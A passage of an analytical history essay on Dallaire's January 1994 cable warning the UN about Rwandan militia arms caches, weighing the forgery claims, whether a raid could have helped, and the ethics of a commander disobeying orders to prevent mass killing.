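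Those who doubt that there was a settled plan for genocide point first to the war. The government had been fighting the RPF since 1990, and by January 1994 an RPF battalion was in the middle of the capital. A party that expected the fighting to resume would also train young men in secret, hide rifles and list people it thought were helping the enemy. They argue that the extremists prepared for war and for attacks on their political rivals, and turned to exterminating the Tutsi only after the president died, when the extremists had taken power and the fighting had started again.

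After 408 days of hearings and 242 witnesses, the Bagosora judges acquitted all four officers of conspiring before 7 April to commit genocide (UN News, 2008). They thought the preparations fitted a plan for genocide, but did not find the evidence strong enough to rule out that the preparations were for a struggle over power. The prosecution had long wanted the tribunal to recognise a common criminal plan, and according to *'Military I' Verdict Is a Fundamental Judgement at ICTR* (2008), the judges still refused to do so.

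The judges said they were deciding whether the prosecution had proved a conspiracy among these four men, not whether anyone in Rwanda had planned the genocide, so the acquittal does not prove, as some people claim, that nobody planned it. They also convicted Bagosora and two of the others of genocide for what they did after 6 April. Bagosora and Anatole Nsengiyumva appealed, and the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda's *Military I Bagosora et al Appeal Judgement* (2011) reduced Bagosora's sentence from life to 35 years and Nsengiyumva's to 15, but left the conspiracy acquittals in place. Nobody at the tribunal could still contest that there had been a genocide, because its appeal judges had ruled in 2006 that this was common knowledge and needed no proof.

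The evidence indicates that by January 1994 leaders of the MRND and the army had created an armed organisation that could kill civilians on a large scale, and that some of its members expected to kill Tutsi. It has not been proved that any of those leaders had already decided to exterminate the Tutsi. Turatsinze may have described the militia accurately but guessed about that decision, or he may have heard about it from people whom the prosecution failed to connect to a plan.

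A massacre can be foreseeable without being planned, although Dobbs describes a heated debate over whether the genocide was "planned, and therefore foreseeable". Anyone who had read Ndiaye's UN report of August 1993 could have expected more massacres of Tutsi if the peace failed. Proof of a secret plan also would not show that UN officials could have known about it. Their responsibility depends on the warnings they had, including Turatsinze's.

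### The claim that the cable is a forgery

Christopher Black, a Canadian lawyer who defended General Ndindiliyimana at the ICTR, has argued that someone fabricated the cable later. It did not become public until November 1995, after the genocide, when many people had an interest in showing that the UN had received a warning.

A forger would have had to fabricate much more than the two-page cable, because other people wrote about it and the informant within days. Dobbs lists three more messages between Kigali and New York on 10 and 11 January under the subject "Contacts with Informant", including one in which headquarters forbade the raid. The French and American embassies reported home on the 12th, and Captain Claeys wrote up meetings with the informant on 13 January, 20 January and 10 February. Hock was assessing the informant's information in Brussels by 2 February.

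The cable numbers are also consistent with Dallaire's cable being genuine. His is number 67, Booh-Booh's of 11 January is number 79, and UNAMIR's of 2 and 3 February are numbers 256 and 267. A forger working in 1995 would have needed to know which number to use.

The people with the most to gain from calling the cable a fake have also accepted it as genuine. Riza, who took responsibility for refusing the raid, described receiving the cable and discussing it for hours. When Dallaire testified under oath that he had sent it and quickly received a reply, Bagosora's lawyer, Raphaël Constant, interrupted only to point out that the cable was already in evidence as exhibit P 32.

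The replies from New York deal with weapons, training and protection, but in the Inquiry's account they do not repeat the informant's suspicion that the Tutsi were to be exterminated, so they do not confirm that part of the cable. There is still no good reason to suspect that someone added the paragraph to a genuine cable, because Dallaire and Marchal both remembered the informant talking about killing Tutsi, and Riza never disputed the passage, although it is the one that most embarrasses his department.

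### Records that are still closed

In 2014 Dobbs wrote that governments and international organisations were still keeping relevant records closed in Washington, New York, Paris, Brussels, Geneva, Arusha and Kigali. Some of the tribunal's evidence about Turatsinze was under seal. The Karemera judgment uses only code letters for many of the witnesses who described his work. The judges also heard some of the evidence in closed session, so readers sometimes have only the judges' summary of it.

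The ICTR closed at the end of 2015 and left its archive to a successor court, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, which keeps it in Arusha. The Mechanism's judges decide whether to lift the protection on a witness's evidence. Secrecy protects witnesses who testified against men with armed supporters, and some of these witnesses still have reason to be afraid. It also means historians depend on leaks and on exceptions like the widow's statement, which the tribunal still considered confidential when Dobbs published it.

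## Whether a raid would have changed what followed

In 1997, Belgium's Senate commission took the view that peacekeepers could have prevented or at least hindered the killing, according to the Los Angeles Times. When Dallaire testified in Arusha in January 2004, The Washington Times wrote that the raids he had wanted "could have prevented the slaughter of up to 1 million people". The United Nations Inquiry thought the cache described in Dallaire's cable was too small to have decided the outcome.

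These judgments partly concern different operations. In the cable, Dallaire proposed seizing one cache at dawn on 12 January 1994. At the 2014 conference in The Hague, he said he had been changing UNAMIR's way of working "from being defensive to offensive", which suggests a series of raids. Raids could have helped by taking rifles from the militia, by showing its leaders that UNAMIR would act, or by producing evidence that foreign governments would have found hard to ignore.

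### Counting the rifles

According to Dallaire's cable, the cache held at least 135 rifles, the informant had already handed out 110 others, and the Interahamwe had trained 1,700 men. The 135 rifles could have armed about 8 per cent of those men. A raid that seized the whole cache would still have left the militia with the other 110 rifles, though only 35 of those had ammunition.

The share is larger if the militia was smaller. Belgian military intelligence wrote on 2 February 1994 that 1,300 young militiamen had reportedly trained outside Kigali, and that there were at least 800 Interahamwe in and around the city. It also repeated the informant's figure of 300 men trained since UNAMIR arrived, so its estimates may partly depend on him.

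| Estimate of the militia | Share that the 135 cached rifles could arm | Share that all 245 rifles could arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 trained men (the informant) | 8% | 14% |
| 1,300 trained men (Belgian intelligence) | 10% | 19% |
| 800 men in and around Kigali, a minimum (Belgian intelligence) | 17% | 31% |

The number of rifles is also uncertain. Dobbs reports that the informant showed UNAMIR about 50 in the MRND's building on 12 January and more than 100 near his home the next evening. Added to the cable's 245, those make about 395, plus any at the two other sites he pointed out. But the cable does not give the location of the 135 rifles, so the two stores may have been that cache, split between two places. The store near his home may also have included rifles that he had told Marchal he had already distributed. Someone could also have moved guns from the party's building to his home between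 the two visits, just as he offered to move guns the other way. The total could therefore be as low as 245.

Dallaire said in The Hague that UNAMIR knew of more than thirty sites, including one on the president's tea plantation. If each site held 50 rifles, about what Captain Deme saw in the party's building, thirty sites would have held 1,500, nearly one for every man the informant said the militia had trained. A series of raids would then have been far more valuable than the single one in the cable. However, the figure of 50 is only an illustration. Dallaire said his men had paid with their own money to get into some of the hiding places, but it is unclear how many of the sites they saw inside.

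### Machetes and the army's guns

Even if UNAMIR had seized every rifle, the killers would still have had the machetes and other simple weapons they used for most of the murders. Rwandan farmers used machetes every day, so UNAMIR could not have collected them all. In a report quoted by Human Rights Watch, Lieutenant Marc Nees, a Belgian intelligence officer with UNAMIR, said that participants in a meeting chaired by Habyarimana on 5 November 1993 had decided to give young militiamen "grenades, machetes and other weapons". If the report was accurate, the rifles were only part of what the militia was receiving.

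Rifles matter more than their share of the killings suggests. A few men with rifles can stop people from escaping or fighting back while others attack with machetes. The informant said the 1,700 men were scattered through Kigali in groups of 40, which makes about 42 groups. The cache held enough rifles to give each group three.

Across much of Rwanda in April, many Tutsi gathered for safety, and for several days the crowds surrounding them mostly held back, unwilling to risk casualties. By about 13 April, soldiers, reservists, Presidential Guards and police had begun to arrive with rifles, grenades and machine guns. Small numbers of them were enough to break the resistance, and the crowds then joined in the killing.

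Those guns came from the army and the police, and Dallaire had not proposed to raid their armouries. The army had also supplied the rifles in the militia's caches, and after a raid on 12 January it would have had twelve weeks to replace them before the genocide began. It was still able to arm the militia after that. According to the Hirondelle News Agency, the judges who tried Ngirumpatse, the MRND's president, found that the Interahamwe received weapons at the Hotel des Diplomates in Kigali on 11 April, with his consent and in Colonel Bagosora's presence.

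The first killings in the capital depended even less on the caches. Dallaire recalled that the Presidential Guard and other elite troops were already deployed when he drove through Kigali on the night of 6 April, about an hour after the president's plane came down. Seizing 135 rifles from the militia might have saved some people in the neighbourhoods where the militia meant to use them, but it would not have disarmed these soldiers.

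### What the militia's leaders would have learned

On 12 January UNAMIR told the president and his party that it knew about the weapons, and then no soldiers came. The leaders of the Interahamwe could tell from this, without seeing headquarters' cables, that UNAMIR would leave the weapons alone. This is why the Inquiry was sure that forbidding the raid had encouraged the extremists. Dallaire had wanted the opposite effect, and according to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, he felt he had to "seize the initiative" from the extremists.

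After the Belgian seizure of 3 January, they reportedly decided to hide their weapons better and stir up trouble for UNAMIR. This is the best evidence of how they would have reacted to a raid. They evidently took the seizure seriously, but it made them more aggressive. They may have drawn the wrong lesson because UNAMIR had given the weapons back to the army. A raid would have been harder to dismiss if UNAMIR had kept the guns and said publicly where it had found them.

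Losing some rifles in a raid would probably not have changed the minds of men who hoped to drive Belgium out by killing its soldiers. But the UN's warning alone had frightened Habyarimana, and some gendarmes did not want to serve the militia. If a raid had made UNAMIR look stronger, people like these might have been more willing to resist the extremists. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

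UNAMIR would also have had to keep finding weapons after a first successful raid. In February, headquarters allowed it to support the gendarmerie in searches. Dallaire said in The Hague that UNAMIR's soldiers formed an outer cordon while gendarmes, accompanied by UN police, searched the building. UNAMIR told the gendarmes about the target only three hours in advance, but the weapons still disappeared. It managed only a couple of these operations. Searches that found nothing probably taught the militia that it could outwit UNAMIR, so a single successful raid in January might have had a short-lived effect.

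### Whether proof would have moved Washington

John Shattuck, the American assistant secretary of state for human rights in 1994, said in The Hague that he had never known about Dallaire's cable. From January to March that year, officials argued over a new presidential directive, PDD-25, that would restrict American support for peacekeeping. Shattuck thought the cable would have given "ammunition" to those who wanted looser restrictions.

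Later in the session, he said that American officials in April had seen a chaotic situation with mass atrocities. If some of them had known that someone had predicted a genocide in some detail back in January, he said, there would have been a much greater debate, and the warning might have reached the press. He thought this "could have made a real difference".

Dallaire disagreed at once, saying, "President Clinton did not want to know." In his view, Clinton had decided through PDD-25 not to help anyone unless American national interests were at stake, and had set up a policy that kept such warnings from reaching him. Lynch (2015), in *Foreign Policy*, presents this as a reply to Shattuck's remark about ammunition, but in the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's transcript Dallaire is answering the later remark about April.

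Dallaire's account conflicts with the date of Clinton's directive, which was 3 May 1994, nearly four weeks into the genocide. In January, Shattuck and his allies could still argue about the policy. But Dallaire was right that Washington showed little interest. Prudence Bushnell, the official in charge of Rwanda in the State Department's Africa bureau, says she would have acted on his warning but insisted that she had never received a cable about it. Dobbs then produced the American embassy's report of 12 January, which had gone to her bureau but made no impression on her.

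A raid would have produced a different kind of evidence from the cable Shattuck and Dallaire were arguing about. Photographs of army rifles in the ruling party's headquarters would have been harder to overlook than an embassy report, and journalists could have published them. The photographs might also have helped officials recognise in April that the killing was organised. Jean-Marc Rochereau de La Sablière, who ran African affairs at the French foreign ministry, could not remember anyone mentioning Dallaire's warning that month.

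However, finding rifles would have proved only that the party was storing weapons, which diplomats in Kigali already knew. Joyce Leader, the American embassy's second-in-command, recalled that when ambassadors asked Habyarimana about the weapons in early January, he told them that arms had been distributed but that the distribution had stopped. To show that the militia meant to exterminate the Tutsi, UNAMIR would have needed something like the informant's lists, and a raid on a weapons store might not have found them.

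Governments had also failed to act on more explicit warnings. Lynch found that in August 1992 Leader had described to Washington an extremist party's ideas that were "widely interpreted as a call for the extermination of Tutsis". On 25 February 1994 Belgium's foreign ministry wrote to its mission at the UN about the "possibility of genocide in Rwanda" and asked how to strengthen UNAMIR. Belgium had soldiers at risk and its foreign minister had just been to Kigali, but it could not persuade other governments. Finding rifles in a raid probably would not have persuaded them either.

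Evidence could even have worked against UNAMIR. Barnett, the political scientist, argued in The Hague that if the Security Council had seen the cable, the United States would have led an effort to close the operation. Washington did not want peacekeepers where there was no peace to keep, and proof that the president's party was secretly arming a militia would have suggested that Rwanda was such a place. Barnett also thought the administration wanted to save money and show Republicans it could be tough on the UN. Shattuck replied that the administration was divided. If he was right, Washington's reaction would have depended on which officials used the evidence first.

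### What could have gone wrong

Dallaire said in The Hague that with such poor intelligence it would have been irresponsible not to mention the risk of a trap. The American embassy's report of 12 January raised the possibility of "a diplomatic or military trap". A military trap would have been an ambush, while a diplomatic one might have been an empty building, which would have let the MRND accuse UNAMIR of raiding a political party for nothing. The accusation could have seemed credible because, as Booh-Booh noticed, every cache on Dallaire's map was on the government's side. Dallaire said only that UNAMIR had not found any hidden RPF weapons, not that there were none.

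UNAMIR could guard against an ambush by scouting the site and calling off the raid if something looked wrong. According to Dallaire, it had already found and dismantled an ambush that the Presidential Guard had prepared for the Belgians. Keeping the raid secret might have been harder, because one of Dallaire's information officers was dating the president's daughter and Dallaire did not know what the officer told her.

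If the militia or the army had fought back, UNAMIR would have had few reinforcements to send, since only the Belgians were well equipped and the armoured carriers had not yet arrived. The Bangladeshis, the other half of the Kigali battalion, might not have helped the Belgians. In April they refused to let Belgian soldiers take refuge in Kigali's Amahoro stadium, according to the Inquiry, and within days they had stopped responding to UNAMIR's orders. But conditions in January were much less frightening, so they might have behaved better then.

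The army might not have fought over a few dozen rifles in a party office, since the seizure of 3 January had apparently not led to a battle. But to achieve anything, UNAMIR would have had to keep the weapons this time, which would have angered the army more.

The gravest danger was that Belgian soldiers would die. If several had died in January, Belgium might have withdrawn three months earlier than it did, and the extremists would have achieved their aim through an operation that UNAMIR itself had started. Headquarters did not remove this danger by forbidding the raid, since the extremists attacked the Belgians by other means in April.

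### How much to claim for a raid

In hindsight, almost any risk to prevent the genocide that began in April can seem worth taking. If a raid had a one in a hundred chance of preventing the roughly 800,000 deaths, it would have saved 8,000 lives on average, many times the number of soldiers it put in danger.

But a failed raid could also have cost lives by ending the mission. Dallaire said that two weeks into the genocide UNAMIR had about 20,000 people under its protection. If all of them would have died without it, a 40 per cent chance of losing the mission would cancel out the 8,000 lives:

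0.01 × 800,000 = 0.40 × 20,000 = 8,000

That is a lot of risk to accept, which favours a raid. But the figure of one in a hundred is invented, and probably much too high for a single cache. At one in a thousand, a 4 per cent chance of losing the mission would cancel the benefit. The calculation also leaves out smaller benefits that nobody can estimate well, such as a militia with fewer guns in some parts of Kigali.

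The cache held too few rifles, by any plausible count, for its seizure to have prevented the genocide. A series of raids would have had a better chance of making the extremists hesitate, if UNAMIR had kept the weapons and publicised what it found. But those raids would have repeatedly put the Belgian troops in danger, and governments would have had to support UNAMIR after its first casualties.

The case for reconnaissance is much stronger. Deme walked into the party's headquarters on 12 January, saw the rifles and came out unharmed. If UNAMIR had been free to look before warning the president, it could have learned what was in the building and then decided whether to launch a raid while the party still thought its weapons were secret.

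## What a commander should do when forbidden to prevent grave harm

On 12 January Dallaire went to see Habyarimana, as headquarters had instructed, and he did not raid the cache. "I was given clear orders that I could not conduct those deterrent operations," he told the ICTR in 2004, according to The Washington Times. But he had other options, some of which would have broken no rules.

### Short of a raid

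Dallaire could keep arguing, and he did, with a long memorandum at the end of January and formal requests in February. The rules allowed this, and the only consequence for him was that officials in New York lost some patience. But this took weeks, and the informant had expected to hand out the weapons within a day or two. When Dallaire wrote the memorandum, the party had known for almost three weeks that UNAMIR knew about its guns.

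Dallaire could also have written to someone more senior, which was probably the best option he did not try. Tripodi (2025) points out in *Rwanda 1994* that Baril, the cable's only addressee, had no power to approve an operation. In a passage of his memoir that Tripodi quotes, Dallaire admitted that he had "no authority" even to raise such a matter with Baril directly, because it should have gone through Booh-Booh. But according to the United Nations Inquiry, force commanders' code cables could go to the Secretary-General or to the heads of the peacekeeping and political departments. Dallaire could have sent a second cable to Boutros-Ghali or Jonah within hours of the refusal. It would have annoyed Annan and Riza, as well as Booh-Booh, who later accused Dallaire of using "parallel networks", but it would have put no soldier in danger.

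Dallaire also had some access to the Security Council. Headquarters had told him and Booh-Booh to brief the American and French ambassadors in Kigali, so he had permission to warn two permanent members. Gharekhan, who briefed the Council for Boutros-Ghali, told the Inquiry that he regularly telephoned special representatives and force commanders before his briefings. Dallaire could have used such a call to describe the registration of the Tutsi. Contacting ambassadors in New York on his own initiative would have bypassed the Secretary-General, and because Rwanda sat on the Council, the news might have reached the militia.

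Going to the press would probably have ended Dallaire's command, since UN officials may not disclose confidential information without permission. It would also have endangered the informant and his family. But publicity can protect people. On 14 April 1994 militiamen stopped Red Cross volunteers in Kigali, dragged six wounded Tutsi out of their ambulance and killed them. Philippe Gaillard, who led the Red Cross delegation, made the killings public with his headquarters' agreement, and international broadcasters carried the news. According to Tripodi, nobody attacked an ambulance again. Dallaire had weaker evidence in January, when he could report only one man's suspicion.

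Dallaire does not appear to have threatened to resign. Another Canadian general, Alain Forand, did so in 1995, when he commanded a UN sector in Croatia. *Where Ethics and Legality Collide* (Reid, 2011) reports that Forand warned the deputy chief of Canada's defence staff that he would resign very publicly if Canada pulled its battalion out of its observation posts when war broke out. Such a threat works only on people who want the officer to stay, and some officials in New York already distrusted Dallaire. If he had left, the weapons would have stayed where they were, and UNAMIR would have lost its most insistent voice before his deputy, Henry Anyidoho of Ghana, had arrived.

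Dallaire tested the limits of his orders. New York had forbidden reconnaissance until it gave further guidance, but Captain Deme went into the MRND's headquarters to look at the guns.

Officers have gone further and won medals for it. Reid describes Jean-Victor Allard, a Canadian battalion commander in Italy in 1944, whose superior ordered him to attack a ridge that two other battalions had just failed to take in daylight. Allard stalled for hours with false excuses and led a successful attack after dark. Rodolfo Sganga, the Italian general who wrote the foreword to Tripodi's book, would probably approve, since he expects his subordinates to depart from his orders when necessary, as long as they pursue his intent. Allard's delay served his superior's intent, which was to take the ridge. Dallaire could not have served headquarters' intent by raiding a party building, because headquarters wanted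 to avoid any use of force.

### Refusing a wrong and acting without authority

The law is clearest when a soldier is ordered to commit a crime. In an example from War on the Rocks, an American soldier ordered to torture a prisoner would have to refuse and could face charges for obeying. Canada's regulations likewise require its officers to obey "lawful commands", according to *Law of Armed Conflict at the Operational Level*, a paper that MacLeod, a Canadian colonel, wrote at his country's staff college.

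Headquarters ordered Dallaire to leave the arms caches alone. To disobey, he would have had to launch an armed operation that his superiors had forbidden, which is different from refusing an order to harm someone. A soldier can refuse to torture without anyone's help, but Dallaire would have needed Marchal and a force of Belgian soldiers. If he had told them that New York had forbidden the raid, they would have had good grounds to refuse, and if he had hidden it from them, he would have been risking their lives on an authority he did not have.

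*Can Soldiers Disobey Lawful Commands in Order to Prevent Crimes?*, a chapter that uses Rwanda and Srebrenica as its examples, argues that soldiers' duty to disobey extends to lawful orders that would "directly contribute" to war crimes by someone else, because their profession obliges them to protect civilians. Which orders this covers depends largely on how "directly" is interpreted. Soldiers who leave a weapons cache alone three months before a massacre contribute to it much less directly than soldiers who drive away from a building that the killers have surrounded.

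Part of what Dallaire did on 12 January came closer to contributing to harm. By telling Habyarimana about the weapons, he and Booh-Booh endangered the informant and gave Habyarimana's party, the MRND, time to move its guns. Dallaire could have refused to go, although Booh-Booh could then have gone alone. He had more freedom to decline the meeting later that day with Ngirumpatse, the party's president. According to the Inquiry, headquarters had told the two men to see Habyarimana, who then suggested that they talk to the party. Unless Booh-Booh insisted, Dallaire could have stayed away without disobeying anyone.

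### The case for disobeying

To justify a raid against orders, one must show that the evidence of planned killing was strong enough, that a raid would probably have reduced the harm, that Dallaire had tried every lawful alternative, and that no order can require a commander to allow such a crime.

On 11 January the evidence was mainly one conversation with an informant whose motives Dallaire himself questioned. The November massacres, the anonymous officers' letter and Saturday's demonstration made the informant's story plausible. Dallaire had no "captured documents" exposing the plan, although Reid writes that he did. Such documents would have been far stronger evidence.

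Deme visited the party's headquarters on 12 January, according to Dobbs, or 13 January, according to Tripodi, and confirmed that the guns existed. In his own book, which Tripodi quotes, Deme remembered about three dozen rifles, fewer than Dobbs reported, with magazines and some grenades but no ammunition for the rifles. He wrote that "there was something wrong" and wondered why a party hiding illegal weapons would leave them in an open room without professional guards.

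After the visit, Dallaire had good evidence of hidden weapons but only weak evidence of a decision to exterminate the Tutsi. Extermination is so terrible that even a small chance of it justifies some risk. That chance certainly justified protecting the informant and alarming Boutros-Ghali, but it justified a raid only if the raid would make extermination less likely.

"I may not stop them," Dallaire said of the raid in the documentary *The Last Just Man*, but he thought he could create enough havoc to throw the militia off balance. Anyone who believed the informant's warning about the Tutsi also had reason to believe that the militia wanted a fight with Belgian soldiers. A raid might have helped, but nobody could have said that week that it probably would.

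Dallaire had clearly not exhausted the lawful routes. He had not written to Boutros-Ghali or the political department, or asked to carry out only the reconnaissance and decide about a raid afterwards. By 3 February, when headquarters turned down a request that Booh-Booh supported, he had a stronger claim to have tried, but he had lost the advantage of surprise. A commander with an urgent warning can reasonably object that three weeks is too long, but headquarters had answered both January cables within a day, so he had time for at least one more appeal.

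The claim that no order can bind a commander to let such a crime happen is most convincing when the crime is happening in front of him. Dallaire's draft rules of engagement covered that situation and treated stopping the crime as a duty. In January, however, he only suspected that someone might commit such a crime later. If that suspicion were enough to justify disobeying orders, a great many commanders could justify attacks. The Genocide Convention of 1948 obliges states to prevent genocide, but it does not authorise individual officers to override their superiors.

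Reid concludes that Dallaire "legally" did the right thing by complying. He also quotes Lewis MacKenzie, a retired Canadian general and critic of Dallaire, who argues that officers should in rare cases disobey "ill-conceived and impossible to execute orders". That exception does not seem to cover New York's order, which may have been ill-conceived but was easy to carry out.

### The case for obeying

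Governments had lent UNAMIR their soldiers for peacekeeping. About 350 of them were unarmed military observers, Dallaire told Maisonneuve (2003). They could not have defended themselves if the army had taken revenge for a raid. Belgium's chief of staff, General Charlier, had told Marchal and the Belgian battalion commanders to put their men's safety before the mission, according to JusticeInfo's *The Belgian Withdrawal Was Not a Rout* (2007). If Dallaire had ordered a raid, he would have been asking them to do the opposite, against the UN's orders.

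The officers under him would also have had to answer for any deaths. Belgium tried Marchal before a military court for failing to foresee and stop the murder of the ten Belgian soldiers in April, and he faced two years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officer on Trial for Deaths in Rwanda*. The court acquitted him. Those soldiers had died on an escort that their UN commanders had ordered, so an officer who lost ten men in a forbidden raid would have had a much weaker defence.

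A raid could have ended the UN mission even if nobody died. UNAMIR was in Rwanda with the government's consent, and Habyarimana could have withdrawn that consent after foreign soldiers broke into his party's headquarters. The decision to take that risk arguably belonged to the Security Council, which had sent the force, rather than to the force's commander in Kigali.

Another concern about defying orders is that every commander might then judge the limits of his own mandate, and UNAMIR already had too much of this. On 8 January Dallaire had told Marchal to use his troops to get politicians through the demonstration to the parliament. Marchal talked him out of it, then asked Brussels what to do about such orders, and Brussels told him to obey the force commander. The commander of the Bangladeshi contingent told Marchal that he wanted his orders in writing. During the genocide Dallaire ordered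 the Bangladeshis to reinforce the few peacekeepers guarding several hundred people at the Hôtel des Mille Collines in Kigali. Their commander protested in a letter that this was too dangerous, and Dallaire withdrew the order. If Dallaire had defied New York in January, he would have been badly placed to demand obedience from officers like these.

A rule that let commanders disobey only to protect civilians would have covered Dallaire but not the Bangladeshi commander, who disobeyed to avoid protecting them. Such a rule would be risky, because officers who want to attack nearly always believe that they are protecting someone. In January 1994, a commander who was wrong about this could have restarted a war.

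Reid proposes an "ethical disobedience clause". An officer who disobeyed would still face charges, but a board of experienced soldiers would first decide whether a reasonable member of their profession would have done the same. If it decided yes, prosecutors would drop the case. Reid wants an outside judgment because people can talk themselves into almost anything they badly want to do. The clause would have been awkward in Rwanda, since a Canadian board would have had to decide whether a Canadian was right to risk Belgian lives. The board would probably have ruled against a raid based only on the cable.

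### Staying with people under threat

Some of Reid's best examples are officers who kept protecting people already in front of them. In August 1995, with shells falling nearby, Forand let refugees into his UN compound in the Croatian town of Knin, against UN policy on neutrality. Earlier that year Guy Tousignant, Dallaire's successor in Rwanda, kept a Zambian battalion at the Kibeho camp for displaced people as Rwandan soldiers closed in, although UN headquarters had forbidden him to use his troops to intervene. Reid puts the death toll at Kibeho at about 4,000 and believes the battalion's presence saved many thousands more. Tousignant later said that disobeying a lawful command is "rarely justifiable", and accepted that other officers might think he was wrong.

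Dallaire says he made a similar choice. By his account, the UN ordered him to withdraw on 21 April 1994 and he refused, because UNAMIR was protecting about 30,000 people. MacLeod argues that the order would have been unlawful, since withdrawing would have been "akin to knowingly facilitating the conditions for murder". He concedes that the Inquiry's report contains no evidence that anyone gave the order, though the UN was considering withdrawal. MacLeod's legal argument is also weak, because the Geneva rules he cites forbid the parties to a civil war to kill civilians but do not clearly oblige a third force to stay and protect them. The moral argument is much stronger, because these people were relying on the UN for protection and would probably have died if it had left.

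### The École Technique Officielle

About 90 Belgian paratroopers under Lieutenant Luc Lemaire were based at this school in southern Kigali. From 7 April, people fleeing the killers came there because they trusted the UN flag. That evening Marchal passed on a new UNAMIR policy that Rwandan refugees had to leave all UN posts by six the next morning. The Belgians let them stay. When Lemaire asked whom he should protect, an operations officer told him to "protect all". By 10 April more than 2,000 people were inside, and militiamen were waiting outside.

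On 11 April French soldiers collected the Europeans and the Rwandan clergy. Lemaire then asked permission to leave while the road was open, and Marchal's approval reached him within ten minutes. At a quarter to two the Belgians drove out, firing into the air to get through the people clinging to their vehicles. Lemaire reported that he was leaving behind two broken-down vehicles and a generator. The militia entered the school at once. They and Rwandan soldiers marched most of the refugees to nearby Nyanza and killed them there. According to Tripodi, about 100 survived.

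The familiar account is that the Belgians left on their own, which makes the massacre a warning about soldiers who act without orders. When Dallaire visited the school in 2004, he said of their departure that "those weren't their orders" and that he would have sent other troops if he had known about the refugees. The Inquiry called the manner of the departure "disgraceful" and said that if the Belgians had left without the force commander's order, UNAMIR had grave problems of command and control.

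The Belgian courts disagreed about who was responsible for the withdrawal. Ruys (2020), in *Mukeshimana-Ngulinzira and Others v. Belgium and Others*, describes a civil case that survivors and relatives brought against Lemaire, Marchal, the battalion commander Joseph Dewez and the Belgian state. In 2010 a Brussels court found that the withdrawal was Belgium's decision, partly because nobody had consulted Dallaire. The appeal court reversed this in 2018. It held that Marchal and Dewez had authorised the withdrawal as UN officers, during an evacuation that Dallaire had agreed to assist. Whether he had approved the withdrawal itself did not matter, the court said. The officers therefore had immunity, and the court did not rule on whether they had acted wrongly. Ruys doubts the reasoning, because the Belgian officers were in frequent contact with Brussels and some of their units had apparently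 stopped answering to UNAMIR.

If the appeal court was right, Lemaire asked his superiors for permission to leave the school and they gave it, but they did not order him to go. He could have stayed without disobeying anyone, which makes the school a worse example for defenders of obedience than the familiar version suggests. His departure left 2,000 people without protection. Tripodi thinks that even a few more hours would have saved many of them, because they could have slipped away in the dark. The Belgians could also have tried to escort the refugees to the Amahoro stadium, about three kilometres away, although moving so many people would have been dangerous.

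Lemaire told the Belgian Senate that his orders had been contradictory and that he would have needed reinforcements. At a hearing in 2010, he said his superiors had told him only of "limited riots", according to JusticeInfo's *ETO Killings* (2010). That excuse is hard to believe, since he had told the Senate that he knew he was leaving the refugees in danger, and that some of them had asked his men to kill them rather than leave them. Marchal told the same hearing, "It was not our mandate and we had just lost ten men." Lemaire's deputy, Jean-Noel Lecomte, said, "We left our consciences there." He thought they had enough ammunition to hold off one or two ordinary attacks.

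Dallaire bears some responsibility too. The Inquiry found no "conscious and consistent orders" down the chain of command about protecting civilians. A clear order to stay at the school might have been enough to protect the civilians there.

What happened at the school is a strong argument for refusing to abandon people, but it does little to justify a raid in January. Lemaire could see who would die if he left, and his soldiers were already keeping the killers out. Dallaire would have had to start a fight to prevent deaths he could only suspect.

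### Dallaire's second thoughts

Dallaire has never sounded at peace with his obedience. In *The Last Just Man* he called UN headquarters' refusal an "incredible response". The Carnegie Council (2003) reports that in a talk in New York he recalled the agony of lacking the authority, troops and equipment to stop the genocide. According to a review of his memoir in The New York Review of Books, he still could not say a decade later whether he should have ignored his orders.

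Tripodi thinks that if officials in New York had lost confidence in Dallaire, they should have replaced him. Instead, they kept him in command and went on refusing his proposals. Dallaire said in the documentary that a headquarters with doubts about a commander will judge all his actions and reports differently. He probably added to those doubts by going around Booh-Booh throughout the mission. Nobody told him to stop, but doing so may have made his lawful appeals easier to dismiss.

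## What the UN changed about warnings, mandates and force

In 1994 no rule clearly allowed Dallaire to protect civilians, none obliged his superiors to warn the Security Council, and the UN had no agreed way of handling an informant. The UN has since written rules on all three. Some follow the Inquiry's recommendations, but the first important rule came two months before the Inquiry's report.

### Permission to protect civilians

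On 22 October 1999 the Security Council created UNAMSIL, a peacekeeping force for Sierra Leone. Many of its tasks resembled UNAMIR's, such as monitoring a ceasefire and helping the parties carry out a peace agreement. But paragraph 14 of *Security Council resolution 1270 (1999) on the situation in Sierra Leone* invoked Chapter VII and allowed the force to protect civilians "under imminent threat of physical violence", within its capabilities and areas of deployment. UNAMSIL was the first peacekeeping force with an explicit mandate to do this.

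According to Keating, the Americans resisted clear wording on the use of force in 1993 because it would turn UNAMIR into a Chapter VII operation. The Sierra Leone resolution avoided this problem by applying Chapter VII to one paragraph of an otherwise ordinary mandate. But the peacekeepers still needed the strength to use their new powers, and the following May rebels took about 500 of them captive.

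In March 2000 Annan asked Lakhdar Brahimi, a former foreign minister of Algeria, to lead a panel on what was wrong with UN peacekeeping. Riza, who had signed the refusal of the raid and was now Annan's chief of staff, stayed with the panel throughout its meetings and answered its questions. The UN published the panel's findings, known as the Brahimi Report, that August in *Identical letters dated 21 August 2000 from the Secretary-General* (2000). The panel wrote that the UN should presume that peacekeepers who witness violence against civilians have the authority to stop it, within their means. The panel based this on the Inquiry, which had said that the mere presence of a UN force leads people to expect protection.

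A commander with an unclear mandate normally has to find words in it that permit what he wants to do, but a presumption in his favour lets him act unless the mandate forbids it. Resolution 872 does not mention protecting civilians from attack, and in April 1994 officers at the École Technique Officielle and elsewhere were unsure what they were allowed to do for the people sheltering with them. Under the presumption, that omission would not have been a reason to leave.

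The presumption would have helped Dallaire much less in January, because it covers violence that peacekeepers witness, and nobody was attacking anyone at the arms cache. Because it is only a presumption, a direct order from New York would still have overridden it. It also permits soldiers to act without requiring them to.

Other parts of the Brahimi Report fit the January case better. The panel warned that a party might consent to peacekeepers only to gain time to re-equip its fighters. It wanted rules of engagement strong enough to deal with people who broke their commitments to a peace agreement or tried to undermine it by violence. The panel wrote that continuing to treat all sides equally when one was clearly breaking the agreement could "amount to complicity with evil". This would have answered the worry that raiding only the government side's caches meant taking sides, provided UNAMIR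 could prove who owned the guns.

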